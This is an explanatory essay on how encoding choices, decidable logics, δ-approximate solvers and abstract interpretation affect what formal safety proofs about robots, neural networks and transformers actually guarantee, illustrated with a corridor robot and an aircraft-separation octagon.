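# How encoding choices for a decidable logic change what an AI safety proof guarantees

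## What does a proof about an AI system say?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, mostly small neural networks that steer a car or advise a pilot. A proof covers every input that a mathematical description of the system allows, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Some AI safety researchers want proofs for this reason, and those in the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme hope to obtain them for far more capable systems. But the proof is about the description, and how much of it carries over to the actual machine depends on choices people made when writing that description, often so that an algorithm could handle it.

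The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) divide verification into two steps. People first model the system and the requirement mathematically, and an algorithm then determines whether the two are compatible. The requirement can be harder to model than the system. For example, nobody knows how to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. Robustness is easier to formalize, since it requires only that small changes to an image not change the answer. So is a kind of fairness that forbids a network that grants credit from using sensitive features. A proof can therefore cover only properties that somebody has managed to formalize, and these may not be the ones people care about most.

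### From the world to a verdict

A *state variable* is a named quantity that records one aspect of a situation, such as a robot's speed. A *state* gives every variable a value. It leaves out anything that has no variable, such as a child in the corridor. A *formula*, such as p ≥ 0, is an expression over the variables that is true or false once they have values. It is *satisfiable* if some choice of values makes it true, *unsatisfiable* if none does, and *valid* if every choice does.

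An *SMT solver* is a program that takes formulas and looks for values that make them all true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theory fixes the meaning of the symbols, such as which numbers exist and what + does to them. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces solvers with a school puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. Written as formulas over whole numbers, the puzzle is a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a. The solver returns "sat" with a = 18 and b = 14.

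They then set an exercise that changes the 22 to 20. No whole numbers satisfy the new equations, so the result is "unsat". If a and b are declared as real numbers instead, the same equations have a solution, with Alice at 16⅔ and Bob at 13⅓. The result depends on which type of number is used to represent an age.

The same search also produces proofs. To show that Y follows from X, the solver looks for a case in which X is true and Y is false. If no such case exists, Y follows. Barrett and colleagues apply this to the syllogism about Socrates. They assert that all humans are mortal, that Socrates is human and that Socrates is not mortal, and the solver returns "unsat".

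A *verifier* takes a description of a system and a *specification*, the formula that defines what counts as safe, and returns a verdict. It is *sound* if everything it declares proved is true of the mathematical description it takes as its reference (its *concrete semantics*). It is *complete* if it proves everything that is true of that description. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. One example is *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), which turns proved models of robots into machine code. The code represents each quantity only as an interval. It rates "a < b" as true when the whole interval for a lies below the interval for b, as false in the reverse case, and as unknown otherwise. Bohrer and colleagues proved that the true and false ratings always agree with exact arithmetic. But if x can lie anywhere between 1 and 3, then the interval for x + 1 is 2 to 4. The two intervals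 overlap, so the code rates x < x + 1 as unknown, even though it is true for every number.

An incomplete verifier wastes its users' time, but an unsound one is much worse because it can certify something false. Even with a soundness theorem, somebody still has to trust some of the software. Bohrer and colleagues list the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solver, and the memory isolation that separates the untrusted controller from the rest of the system.

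People first choose state variables to represent the part of the world that seems to matter. They then write the system, its surroundings and the requirement as a formula over those variables, a translation called the *encoding*. Finally, the solver decides the formula, and soundness is a property of this step only.

### The two premises between "proved" and "safe"

Call the encoded system and its surroundings M, and the specification S. A successful proof establishes "M satisfies S". In differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physics, the claim has this form:

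A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S

It means that if the starting condition A holds, then S holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts (ctrl) and the physical system evolves (plant). M consists of A, ctrl and plant.

"The deployed system is safe" is a different sentence, with no M and no S in it. Getting there takes two further premises:

- *Coverage:* M covers what really happens. Every course of events that the deployed system can produce, once somebody records it in the state variables, is among the behaviours of M.
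- *Meaning:* S implies what people mean by safe. Any course of events whose record satisfies S is one that the people concerned would call safe.

Together with the proof, these two premises imply that the system is safe. Let b be any real course of events, and let d(b) be its record in the state variables. Then d(b) is a behaviour of M by coverage, so it satisfies S by the proof, and so b is safe by the meaning premise. If either premise fails, the system may still be safe, but the argument no longer proves it. A better solver cannot repair the argument, because a solver handles only formulas, and d connects formulas to the world.

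Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that if the real system fits the model, the proved properties hold for it; "Otherwise, all bets are off." They think every model of a physical system deviates from the world somewhere, usually because of faults, uncertain sensors, disturbed actuators, physics simplified to make a proof possible, or unrealistically strong assumptions about other agents. They also reasonably argue that a result about a simple model is more useful than a failed attempt on a complicated one.

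The meaning premise causes problems even in pure software, which requires no model of physics. The reference manual of Lean, a programming language and proof checker, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Its strictest checking procedure is for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", but the manual lists human error in the theorem statement as an issue that remains after all of those checks.

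de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a theorem that makes the point concrete. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved that for every input under 1 GiB, at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The size limit is a condition inside the theorem, where a user can read it. What "compress" means is less visible. A program that left all data exactly as it found them would satisfy the same equation, so anyone who wants smaller files needs a further theorem, or a test.

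Platzer's lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* go through the dynamic-logic formula part by part and list what can still go wrong after the proof. The modelled controller may differ from the software, and the modelled plant may differ from real physics. The safety property S may be the wrong one to prove, which the slides call the "Right answer to wrong question". The assumption A may be so restrictive that nobody can ever turn the system on. If no state satisfies A, the proof is *vacuous*, meaning that the formula is true but applies to no real case.

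### A robot in a corridor

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use an example small enough to prove by hand, which they simplified from one by Bohrer and colleagues. A robot drives along a corridor towards an obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is p and its speed is v. The controller chooses a new speed at the start of each control cycle, and a cycle lasts at most T seconds. Safety means p ≥ 0. The rule for the controller is to choose any v such that

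v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0.

In words, the robot never backs up, and it never drives so fast that a full period at that speed would carry it past the obstacle.

The claim is that if p ≥ 0 at the start, then p ≥ 0 always. The proof is by induction on the control cycles. The starting condition gives p ≥ 0 at the beginning of the first cycle. Now suppose that p ≥ 0 at the beginning of some cycle, and that the controller picks a speed v that obeys the rule. After t seconds of this cycle the distance is p − tv. Since t is at most T and v is not negative, tv is at most Tv, so

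p − tv ≥ p − Tv ≥ 0.

The distance is therefore never negative during the cycle. Each cycle starts where the last one ended, so the same argument applies to every cycle. The controller also always has a permitted choice, because v = 0 obeys the rule whenever p ≥ 0. A property like p ≥ 0, which holds at the start and remains true after every cycle, is a *loop invariant*. Finding one reduces a claim about unlimited time to a claim about a single cycle.

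A solver can check that single cycle. It searches for real numbers p, v, T and t with p ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, p − Tv ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ T and p − tv < 0. The last condition contradicts the others because it would make tv larger than p, and therefore larger than Tv, which with v ≥ 0 requires t > T. No solution exists, so the inductive step holds.

The rule is a *control envelope*, which gives a set of permitted actions for each state rather than a single speed. This makes it useful for neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives a specification for the network from a proved envelope, and then uses network verification tools to check the network against it. In the corridor, this means checking whether the speed that the network chooses obeys the rule for every p ≥ 0.

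The 2025 paper tries this with an SMT solver on a simple function, v = 10 − 100/(p + 10), in place of a network. For T = 1, the check is also easy to do by hand. The function equals 10p/(p + 10), which is never negative and is at most p because p + 10 is at least 10. So a robot that follows this function is safe for unlimited time, provided that the formulas describe the robot accurately in every respect.

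A proof can succeed even when a small error makes its model of the robot wrong. The paper by Teuber and colleagues gives the law of motion as p′ = v, which means that the distance to the obstacle grows at rate v, although the robot is driving towards it. Bohrer and colleagues have the correct sign, with distance shrinking at rate v. With the wrong sign, the corridor proof, which involves only one wall, would still succeed, so a solver would not reveal the error. The proof would succeed even for a controller that could choose any forward speed, because driving forward in that model takes the robot away from the obstacle. The error is almost certainly only in the printed text, since Teuber and colleagues also report a proof for a robot that moves both ways between two walls, and that version is false with the wrong sign.

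### What the encoding settled in advance

The corridor proof is correct, and it is correct about a very particular robot. Its encoding choices fall into six kinds.

| Kind of choice | In the corridor proof |
|---|---|
| Logic | The requirement is a yes-or-no formula over real numbers, with no probabilities and no degrees of harm. |
| Abstraction | Any controller that obeys the rule stands in for the one that is actually running; p, v and a clock stand in for the whole robot. |
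| Arithmetic | The values of p, v and T, and the product Tv, are exact. |
| Time and space | The corridor has one dimension and the robot is a point. Speed is constant within a cycle, and no cycle overruns T. |
| Surroundings | The obstacle stays still. The sensor reports the true distance. The motors obey every command at once. |
| Meaning of words | "Safe" means p ≥ 0. |

Some of these choices are harmless, and some make the proof cover more than it has to, such as letting any rule-abiding controller stand in for the real one. Others are justified only for certain machines. Bohrer and colleagues also let the robot change speed instantly, because their robot drives slowly relative to its braking power. That argument would not work well for a truck. They consider assumptions about the environment just as safety-critical as the control logic, yet Teuber and colleagues observe that many case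 studies assume ideal sensing, actuation and computation for simplicity. These assumptions matter in the corridor, because close to the obstacle even a minute error in v can cause a collision.

Most of the table concerns the coverage premise and the last row concerns the meaning premise, but the two are hard to separate in practice. If the robot is 10 metres from the obstacle and T is one second, the rule permits a speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), since p − Tv is then exactly zero. One second later the robot touches the obstacle at that speed, the controller commands v = 0, and the modelled robot stops instantly. Because p is never negative, the run is safe under the specification. A specification of p ≥ 0.5, with a matching rule, would keep the robot at least half a metre from the obstacle, but someone would have to decide whether that is enough for a real robot, which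 cannot stop instantly.

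## Which logics are decidable, and what does each leave out?

The solver query for the corridor robot contains the product tv, where both the time t and the speed v are unknown. Some of the fastest solvers use a logic that does not allow such products, so someone must remove tv before using them. One way is to fix the cycle length T at one second and argue that a robot that only drives forward is closest to the obstacle at the end of the cycle. This leaves the condition p − v ≥ 0 to check. The argument is correct, but a person made it outside the logic, so the solver's soundness does not guarantee it.

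A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether a formula is true (or satisfiable). Such algorithms exist only for logics that limit what a formula can express, and richer logics usually take longer to decide. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how running time grows with the length of the formula. *Polynomial* growth, such as the square or cube of the length, counts as manageable. A problem is in *NP* if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is *NP-complete* if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, although solvers handle many large practical instances.

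| Logic | Sample formula | What it cannot express | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | obstacle → brake | How far away the obstacle is | NP-complete |
| Bit-vectors | x + 1 > x | Numbers too large for the chosen number of bits | NP-complete, once every number is written out in bits |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 2x = 2y + 1 | Fractions; products of two unknowns | NP-complete without quantifiers, at most triply exponential with them |
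| Linear real arithmetic | p − v ≥ 0 | Circles; products of two unknowns | NP-complete if the only quantifier is "there is" |
| Polynomial real arithmetic | x² + y² ≥ 250,000 | Sine, exponential growth, "x is a whole number" | At most doubly exponential |
| Finite-state temporal logic | always (alarm → eventually stopped) | Quantities with infinitely many values; deadlines in seconds | Linear in the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no variable |

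*Quantifiers* are the phrases "for all" and "there is".

### From switches to polynomials

In propositional logic, every variable is true or false. The formula "obstacle → brake" requires the robot to brake whenever there is an obstacle, but someone has to decide beforehand how near an object must be to count as an obstacle. Bit-vector logic also includes numbers with a fixed number of bits. It stays decidable because a solver can replace an 8-bit number with eight true-or-false variables, and an addition with the circuit that performs it. Bit-vector arithmetic also matches a processor's integer arithmetic. The formula x + 1 > x holds for every integer and every real number, but it fails when x is the 8-bit number 255, because adding 1 gives 0.

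Linear integer arithmetic, also called Presburger arithmetic, covers integers of any size and suits counters and queues. A formula may add unknowns and multiply them by constants, but it may not multiply unknowns together. The formula 2x = 2y + 1 has solutions in the real numbers but none in the integers.

Linear real arithmetic has the same operations on real numbers. Bollig distinguishes the two with the statement that a third number lies between any two different numbers, which is true of the reals but false of the integers. He proves the logic decidable with a *Büchi automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads an endless string of symbols and accepts it if it passes through a marked state infinitely often. A real number written in binary is such a string, and the automaton can read several numbers side by side. It checks x + y = z column by column, storing only the carry.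 Other constructions handle "or", "not" and "there is". The formula is true if the resulting automaton accepts at least one string, which an algorithm can check in time linear in the automaton's size. Such a machine cannot multiply two unknowns, because it would have to store more and more digits.

Alfred Tarski found a different method that allows multiplication of real numbers. His algorithm was too slow to be practical. Later ones still take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a number with 309 digits when n is 10. However, they solve small queries, such as the one about the corridor, quickly.

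Arithmetic with addition and multiplication is decidable over the reals. Over the integers it is undecidable, a result Bollig credits to Gödel. A polynomial formula about one real number can only define a set made of finitely many points and intervals, so it cannot define the integers. Adding sine removes this limit, because sin x = 0 holds exactly at the multiples of π, and a formula can use those to define the integers, which makes the logic undecidable. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) points out that with sine, even formulas whose only quantifier is "there is" are undecidable.

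This complicates verifying a vehicle that turns, because its position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. A common workaround is to replace them with two variables, c and s, and require c² + s² = 1. This represents the direction exactly, but the formula no longer contains the angle.

Temporal logic describes sequences of states. The sample formula in the table requires that the robot eventually stops after every alarm, so a robot that stops a year later satisfies it. To check such a formula, a tool builds an automaton that accepts only violations, then searches for a run of the system that the automaton accepts. The search is quick for each state, but a system with 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion possible states.

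Requirements for controllers tend to mix time with arithmetic. Bollig gives the example that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it must soon fall below it again. *Hybrid systems* combine discrete steps with continuous motion, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one ever reaches an unsafe state. The corridor robot is a hybrid system. Its proof worked because a person supplied the loop invariant p ≥ 0, leaving only a formula of polynomial arithmetic to decide. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant in every case.

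### An octagon in place of a circle

Suppose two aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart. If x and y are the east-west and north-south distances between them, the requirement is x² + y² ≥ 250,000. Polynomial arithmetic can use that formula as it stands. Linear arithmetic has no squares, so somebody has to replace the unsafe disc with a polygon. An octagon with sides facing the main compass directions takes eight inequalities, which one can abbreviate as

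|x| < a, |y| < a and |x| + |y| < √2·a,

where a is the distance from the centre to each side.

If an engineer puts the corners of the octagon on the circle, a is 500 × cos 22.5°, or 461.9 feet, and the octagon leaves out about 10% of the disc. An aircraft 480 feet due east of the other lies outside the octagon, so the formula classifies it as safe. A solver can then "prove" that a flight plan is safe even though it breaks the 500-foot rule. The proof follows correctly from the formula, because the octagon excludes that position.

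The alternative is to let the sides touch the circle from outside, so that a is 500 feet and the corners are 541.2 feet from the centre. No position within 500 feet can then pass as safe, but some positions farther away cause false alarms. At 490 feet east and 200 feet north, for example, the aircraft are 529 feet apart and the formula still classes this as a violation. For a safety proof, false alarms are the better kind of error. Using more sides reduces them but requires more inequalities. The corners are 509.8 feet from the centre with 16 sides and 502.4 feet with 32.

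Even the larger octagon works only if its constant is rounded up. Linear real arithmetic, as Bollig defines it, allows only fractions as constants, and √2 × 500 = 707.106… is not a fraction. Rounding it down to 707 would count two aircraft that are 353.53 feet apart in each direction as safe, although the distance between them is 499.97 feet. Rounding up to 708 avoids this.

### How the network decides the logic

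With neural networks, the choice of logic depends largely on the *activation function*, which each neuron applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. The commonest in verification is *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If z is the weighted sum and y the output, Bollig encodes the neuron as a linear equation for z together with

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

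Doing this for every neuron turns the whole network into a formula in linear real arithmetic, whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The formula is exact for a network that computes with real numbers, though actual networks round their results.

Deciding whether the network misbehaves on any input is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the "or" in each neuron's encoding. Fixing which side holds for every neuron leaves a linear program, which the solver can solve in polynomial time. But 100 neurons allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations.

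Bollig shows the hardness with *3-SAT*, the problem of satisfying many conditions at once, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true". If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

is 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise. A small network can add up these values for k conditions, so asking whether its output can ever be k amounts to solving the 3-SAT problem. (The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, and a few more neurons take care of that.) In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had generated a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, is false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Such a proof removes some lower bounds on running time but no undecidability result.

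Very narrow networks are mostly no easier to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer but is NP-complete with four, even if the network's only input is a single number between 0 and 1. The proof encodes all the true-or-false values in the digits of that number.

The requirement must also be expressible in the logic. Bollig's robustness formula measures a change to an image by *Manhattan distance*, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all pixels, because ordinary (Euclidean) distance needs squares. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, a change spread evenly over all 784 pixels has a Manhattan distance 28 times its Euclidean distance. A proof of robustness up to Manhattan distance ε therefore does not cover an even change of Euclidean distance ε.

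**Loops.** A controller runs repeatedly, and its next input depends on its last output. In the simplest version, a network takes its own output as its next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network with four neurons per layer, run this way, can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the network's four numbers store the machine's memory in their base-4 digits, using only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between these digits is necessary because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and could not otherwise tell neighbouring memories apart. Another number permanently flags any input found not to encode a memory, which is necessary because verifiers check whole regions of inputs.

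Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether such a network ever reaches a given region, since it could also decide whether any given program halts. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary (as a row of strokes), where 1,000 steps take 1,000 symbols. In binary, the same limit takes only ten digits, and the problem is complete for *NEXPTIME*, the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time.

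**Smooth activations.** Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, y = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), instead of ReLU. Encoding the sigmoid as y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ requires both multiplication and the exponential function. *Tarski's exponential function problem* is the question of whether real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable. Isac and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying networks with smooth and piecewise-smooth activations is equivalent to this problem. Bollig's version of the proof shows why a cleverer encoding would not help. Formulas about networks with a few standard activations can define the logarithm, and through it the exponential. They can also define multiplication, because rs = e^(ln r + ln s) for positive numbers. A general and exact verifier for these networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

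In late 2026 it was still unknown whether real arithmetic with exponentiation is decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that it is decidable if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true, which says roughly that the exponential function satisfies no algebraic relations beyond the obvious ones. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, also assumed the conjecture and proved that a simple set of axioms is enough to prove or disprove every sentence of this arithmetic. An algorithm could then list proofs from the axioms until it finds one that settles a given sentence. Any answer it gave would be correct even if the conjecture is false, because the axioms are true of the real numbers either way. The conjecture only guarantees that the algorithm always gives an answer. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still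 describes decidability as a conjecture, and in November D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture.

**Transformers.** Language models are transformers, networks that process a text by letting each position draw information from others. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders that read a text and accept or reject it, and asks whether a given encoder accepts any text. Most verification tasks include this question. For example, to prove that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value, one checks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

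The question is undecidable for idealized encoders, which compute with exact numbers on texts of any length. Sälzer and colleagues prove this by having an encoder check solutions to a tiling puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. The question remains undecidable at *log precision*, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable when the number of bits is fixed, as on real hardware. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position codes, so the codes eventually repeat and the encoder can no longer distinguish all positions in the text.

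A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve. The fixed-width problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which implies, without any unproved hypothesis, that every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some inputs. Limiting the length of the text also gives decidability, because an algorithm could try every text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. These results rule out, in theory or in practice, a verifier that is automatic, sound and complete, though a sound verifier that sometimes gives up is still possible.

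### Accepting a small error

If exact answers are out of reach, one can ask for slightly inexact ones. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, propose a solver that takes a formula and a small positive number δ and returns one of two answers:

- *unsat*: the formula has no solution.
- *δ-sat*: the formula has a solution after loosening by δ.

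Loosening a formula means rewriting it so that it contains only equations of the form f = 0, then replacing each with |f| ≤ δ. The answer "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution, while "δ-sat" means only that the loosened formula has one. If the loosened formula has a solution but the original does not, both answers are true and the solver may return either.

This change makes a large class of problems decidable, including those with sine, the exponential and most differential equations, provided that every variable has a bounded range. For a single equation f(x) = 0 with x between 0 and 1, the algorithm can lay a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any x and the nearest grid point, then compute f at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is smaller in size than δ/2, the true value there is smaller than δ, and the answer is "δ-sat".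 Otherwise |f| is above 3δ/8 at every grid point, so it stays above δ/8 everywhere and the answer is "unsat". With sine and the exponential, the problem is NP-complete, while the exact version is undecidable.

A safety proof needs the solver to return "unsat" for a formula that describes a violation. If the solver instead returns "δ-sat", the system may be unsafe, or it may only come close to being unsafe. Gao and colleagues argue that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. That is reasonable, but such a solver can fail to confirm a true theorem. The corridor rule lets the robot stop exactly at the obstacle, so the loosened query has a solution however small δ is, and the solver may return "δ-sat" each time. A rule with some margin, such as p − Tv ≥ 0.5, solves this. With speeds of at most 10 metres per second and δ = 0.01, even the loosened query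 has no solution, so the solver must return "unsat".

A "δ-sat" answer is not a proof of safety when the formula describes safe behaviour. If somebody asks the solver for a speed that satisfies p − Tv ≥ 0, it may return one that satisfies only p − Tv ≥ −δ, and the robot can end up as much as δ past the obstacle. In their other paper, Gao and colleagues put the approximation in the negative answer instead. For formulas with "for all" and "there is" in any order, their algorithm reports either that the formula itself is true or that a slightly stricter version of it is false. So if the formula states that the system is safe, an answer of "true" proves it.

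How much a given δ loosens a requirement depends on how the requirement is written. Suppose δ = 0.001 and two aircraft violate the requirement when they come within 500 feet of each other. If the formula for the violation is x² + y² < 250,000, loosening it by δ moves the boundary by about a millionth of a foot. If both sides are divided by 250,000 to keep the numbers small, the same δ moves the boundary by three inches.

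The bounded ranges are also a restriction. Gao and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable if either the bounds or the tolerance is removed. When they apply the method to a system that runs over time, "unsat" establishes safety only up to a chosen number of steps. Proving safety beyond that requires a loop invariant.

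## When does a property proved of an abstraction hold of the system?

Checking against the octagon drawn outside the 500-foot circle can raise false alarms, but it never misses a violation. *Abstract interpretation* is a general theory of simplifications with this property. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a single approach to program analysis methods that had seemed unrelated, and since 2018 researchers have also applied it to neural networks. The analysis computes an *over-approximation*, a description that includes everything the system can do and perhaps some things it cannot. The fewer impossible behaviors it includes, the higher its *precision*.

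### Replacing sets with descriptions

The method in Cousot (2000) begins with a program's *concrete semantics*, a mathematical definition of everything the program can do. No computer can calculate this in general, so people design an approximation of it and check the specification against that. For a neural network, the concrete semantics can be the set of all outputs it produces for inputs in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the analysis uses descriptions that a computer can store, such as an interval with a lower and an upper end. The set of available descriptions is the *abstract domain*.

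Two maps connect descriptions with sets. The *concretization* map γ turns a description into the set it stands for, so γ([0, 2]) is the set of all real numbers from 0 to 2. The *abstraction* map α turns a set into the narrowest description that covers it. For the set {0, 0.3, 2}, this is [0, 2]. Going from the set to the interval and back adds numbers such as 1, but it never loses one. The two maps form a *Galois connection*, which means that for every set S and every description a,

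α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a).

The sign ⊆ means that one set lies inside another, and ⊑ means the same for descriptions, as in [0, 1] ⊑ [0, 2]. It follows that α(S) covers S and lies inside every other description that covers S. Some domains have no such α. For example, a disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because one can always cut a corner off an enclosing polygon and still cover the disc. An analysis may then use any polygon that covers the disc, since soundness depends only on γ.

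The analysis also replaces each step of the system. Let F be a real step, such as one layer of a network, and F♯ its counterpart for descriptions. Then F♯ is sound if, for every description a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

In words, if a value fits the description before the step, the result fits the new description after it. Adding 1 to an interval shifts both ends by 1. ReLU applies to each end separately, because it never decreases. Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], since the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest.

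Sound steps combine into a sound analysis. If G is the next step, then

G(F(γ(a))) ⊆ G(γ(F♯(a))) ⊆ γ(G♯(F♯(a))).

The first inclusion holds because F♯ is sound and a larger set of inputs can only give G more results. The second holds because G♯ is sound. So it is enough to prove soundness once for each kind of operation, however many layers the network has.

For a system that runs in a loop, the analysis must find a description a that covers the starting states and satisfies F♯(a) ⊑ a. By the same induction as in the corridor proof, every state that the loop can reach then fits a, so a is a loop invariant. Repeating the step may never produce such a description. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and grows by 1 gives [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. Cousot and Cousot handle such cases with approximations that finish in finitely many steps, for instance by jumping to [0, ∞). The analysis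 remains sound after the jump, but the new description may be too broad to prove the property.

Let R be the set of states that the system can reach under the concrete semantics, and let A be the set that the final description stands for. Soundness gives R ⊆ A, so if A contains no bad state, neither does R. A safety proof about the over-approximation A therefore also holds for the concrete semantics. If A contains a bad state, the analysis is inconclusive, because the approximation may have added that state.

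### One small function

Let f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. If x is negative, the second term is 0 and f(x) = x + 1. Otherwise, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The outputs are exactly the numbers from 0 to 1. If the specification is f(x) ≥ −0.5, it holds with a margin of 0.5.

Interval analysis cannot prove it. Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], ReLU(x + 1) does too. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], which includes values below −0.5. The −1 comes from using x = −1 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, although x has the same value in both. An interval gives the range of one quantity but not its relation to others, which is also why VeriPhy rated x < x + 1 as unknown.

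The corridor robot example has the same problem. With T = 1, the rule is 0 ≤ v ≤ p. If p lies between 0 and 10, so does v, and intervals put the distance after one second, p − v, between −10 and 10. Intervals bound each variable separately, so they cannot express the condition v ≤ p or exclude a robot that is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second.

Splitting the input region at 0 helps for f. When x is between −1 and 0, the intervals give [0, 1] − [0, 0] = [0, 1]. When x is between 0 and 1, they give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. Both lower bounds are 0, so f is never negative and the specification holds. The upper bound is still 2, twice the true maximum. Splitting the right half into smaller pieces lowers this bound, since a piece of width h gives [1 − h, 1 + h]. A hundred equal pieces are enough to prove f ≤ 1.01, but no finite number of pieces proves f ≤ 1.

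Another remedy is a domain that can represent relations. In a *zonotope*, every quantity is a sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here x is simply ε₁. The quantity x + 1 = 1 + ε₁ is never negative, so ReLU leaves it alone. But x itself can have either sign, and the graph of ReLU then has a bend, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) encloses in a parallelogram:

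ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂,

where the new unknown ε₂ accounts for the error. Subtracting gives f = 0.75 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂, which lies between 0 and 1.5. The shared ε₁ partly cancels, and that is enough to prove the specification without a split. Zonotopes are not better in every respect, however. The parallelogram allows ReLU(x) to be as low as −0.5, which the plain interval rules out.

*Convex polyhedra* allow any combination of linear inequalities. If y stands for ReLU(x), the tightest convex shape around the graph is a triangle:

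y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Since f = x + 1 − y, the third inequality gives f ≥ (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0 and the second gives f ≤ 1. The triangle therefore yields the exact range, [0, 1]. It takes more computation than intervals do, because finding a bound from many such inequalities means solving a linear program. With intervals, the computer stores two numbers for each neuron and does little more than evaluate the network twice.

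Verification tools often combine bounds that are quick to compute with splitting. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes two ways to split: dividing the input region, or treating the positive and negative cases of a neuron separately. A tool stops once it has proved the property on every part or found one real counterexample. Splitting every neuron makes the linear inequalities exact, but it brings back the exponential number of combinations.

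A failed proof can also show where to refine the abstraction. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a procedure that checks whether a suspected violation occurs in the actual system. If it does not, the violation is *spurious*, and the tool refines the abstraction and tries the proof again.

### Which properties carry over

A system is a *refinement* of its over-approximation, which means that it has the same behaviours or fewer. A property proved of the over-approximation therefore holds of the system if it remains true when behaviours are removed. An *under-approximation*, such as a set of test runs, may leave out real behaviours.

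| Claim | Proved of an over-approximation | Proved of an under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never passes the obstacle. | Holds of the system | May fail, because a missing run may be the bad one |
| The robot can reach its charging station. | May fail, because the good run may be an impossible one | Holds of the system |
| Nobody can infer a secret from the output. | May fail | May fail |

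The second row matters for control envelopes. The corridor rule lets the robot drive right up to the obstacle, so if its charging station is just in front of the obstacle, some runs of the model reach the station. A controller that always commands v = 0 also obeys the rule, so the safety proof applies to it, but the robot never reaches the station to charge its battery.

A requirement such as "the robot eventually stops after every alarm" is about all runs, so a proof of it for the abstraction also holds for the system if the abstraction covers all the system's complete runs, including those in which the system gets stuck. Such proofs are often hard to obtain because over-approximation tends to add runs in which the required event never happens.

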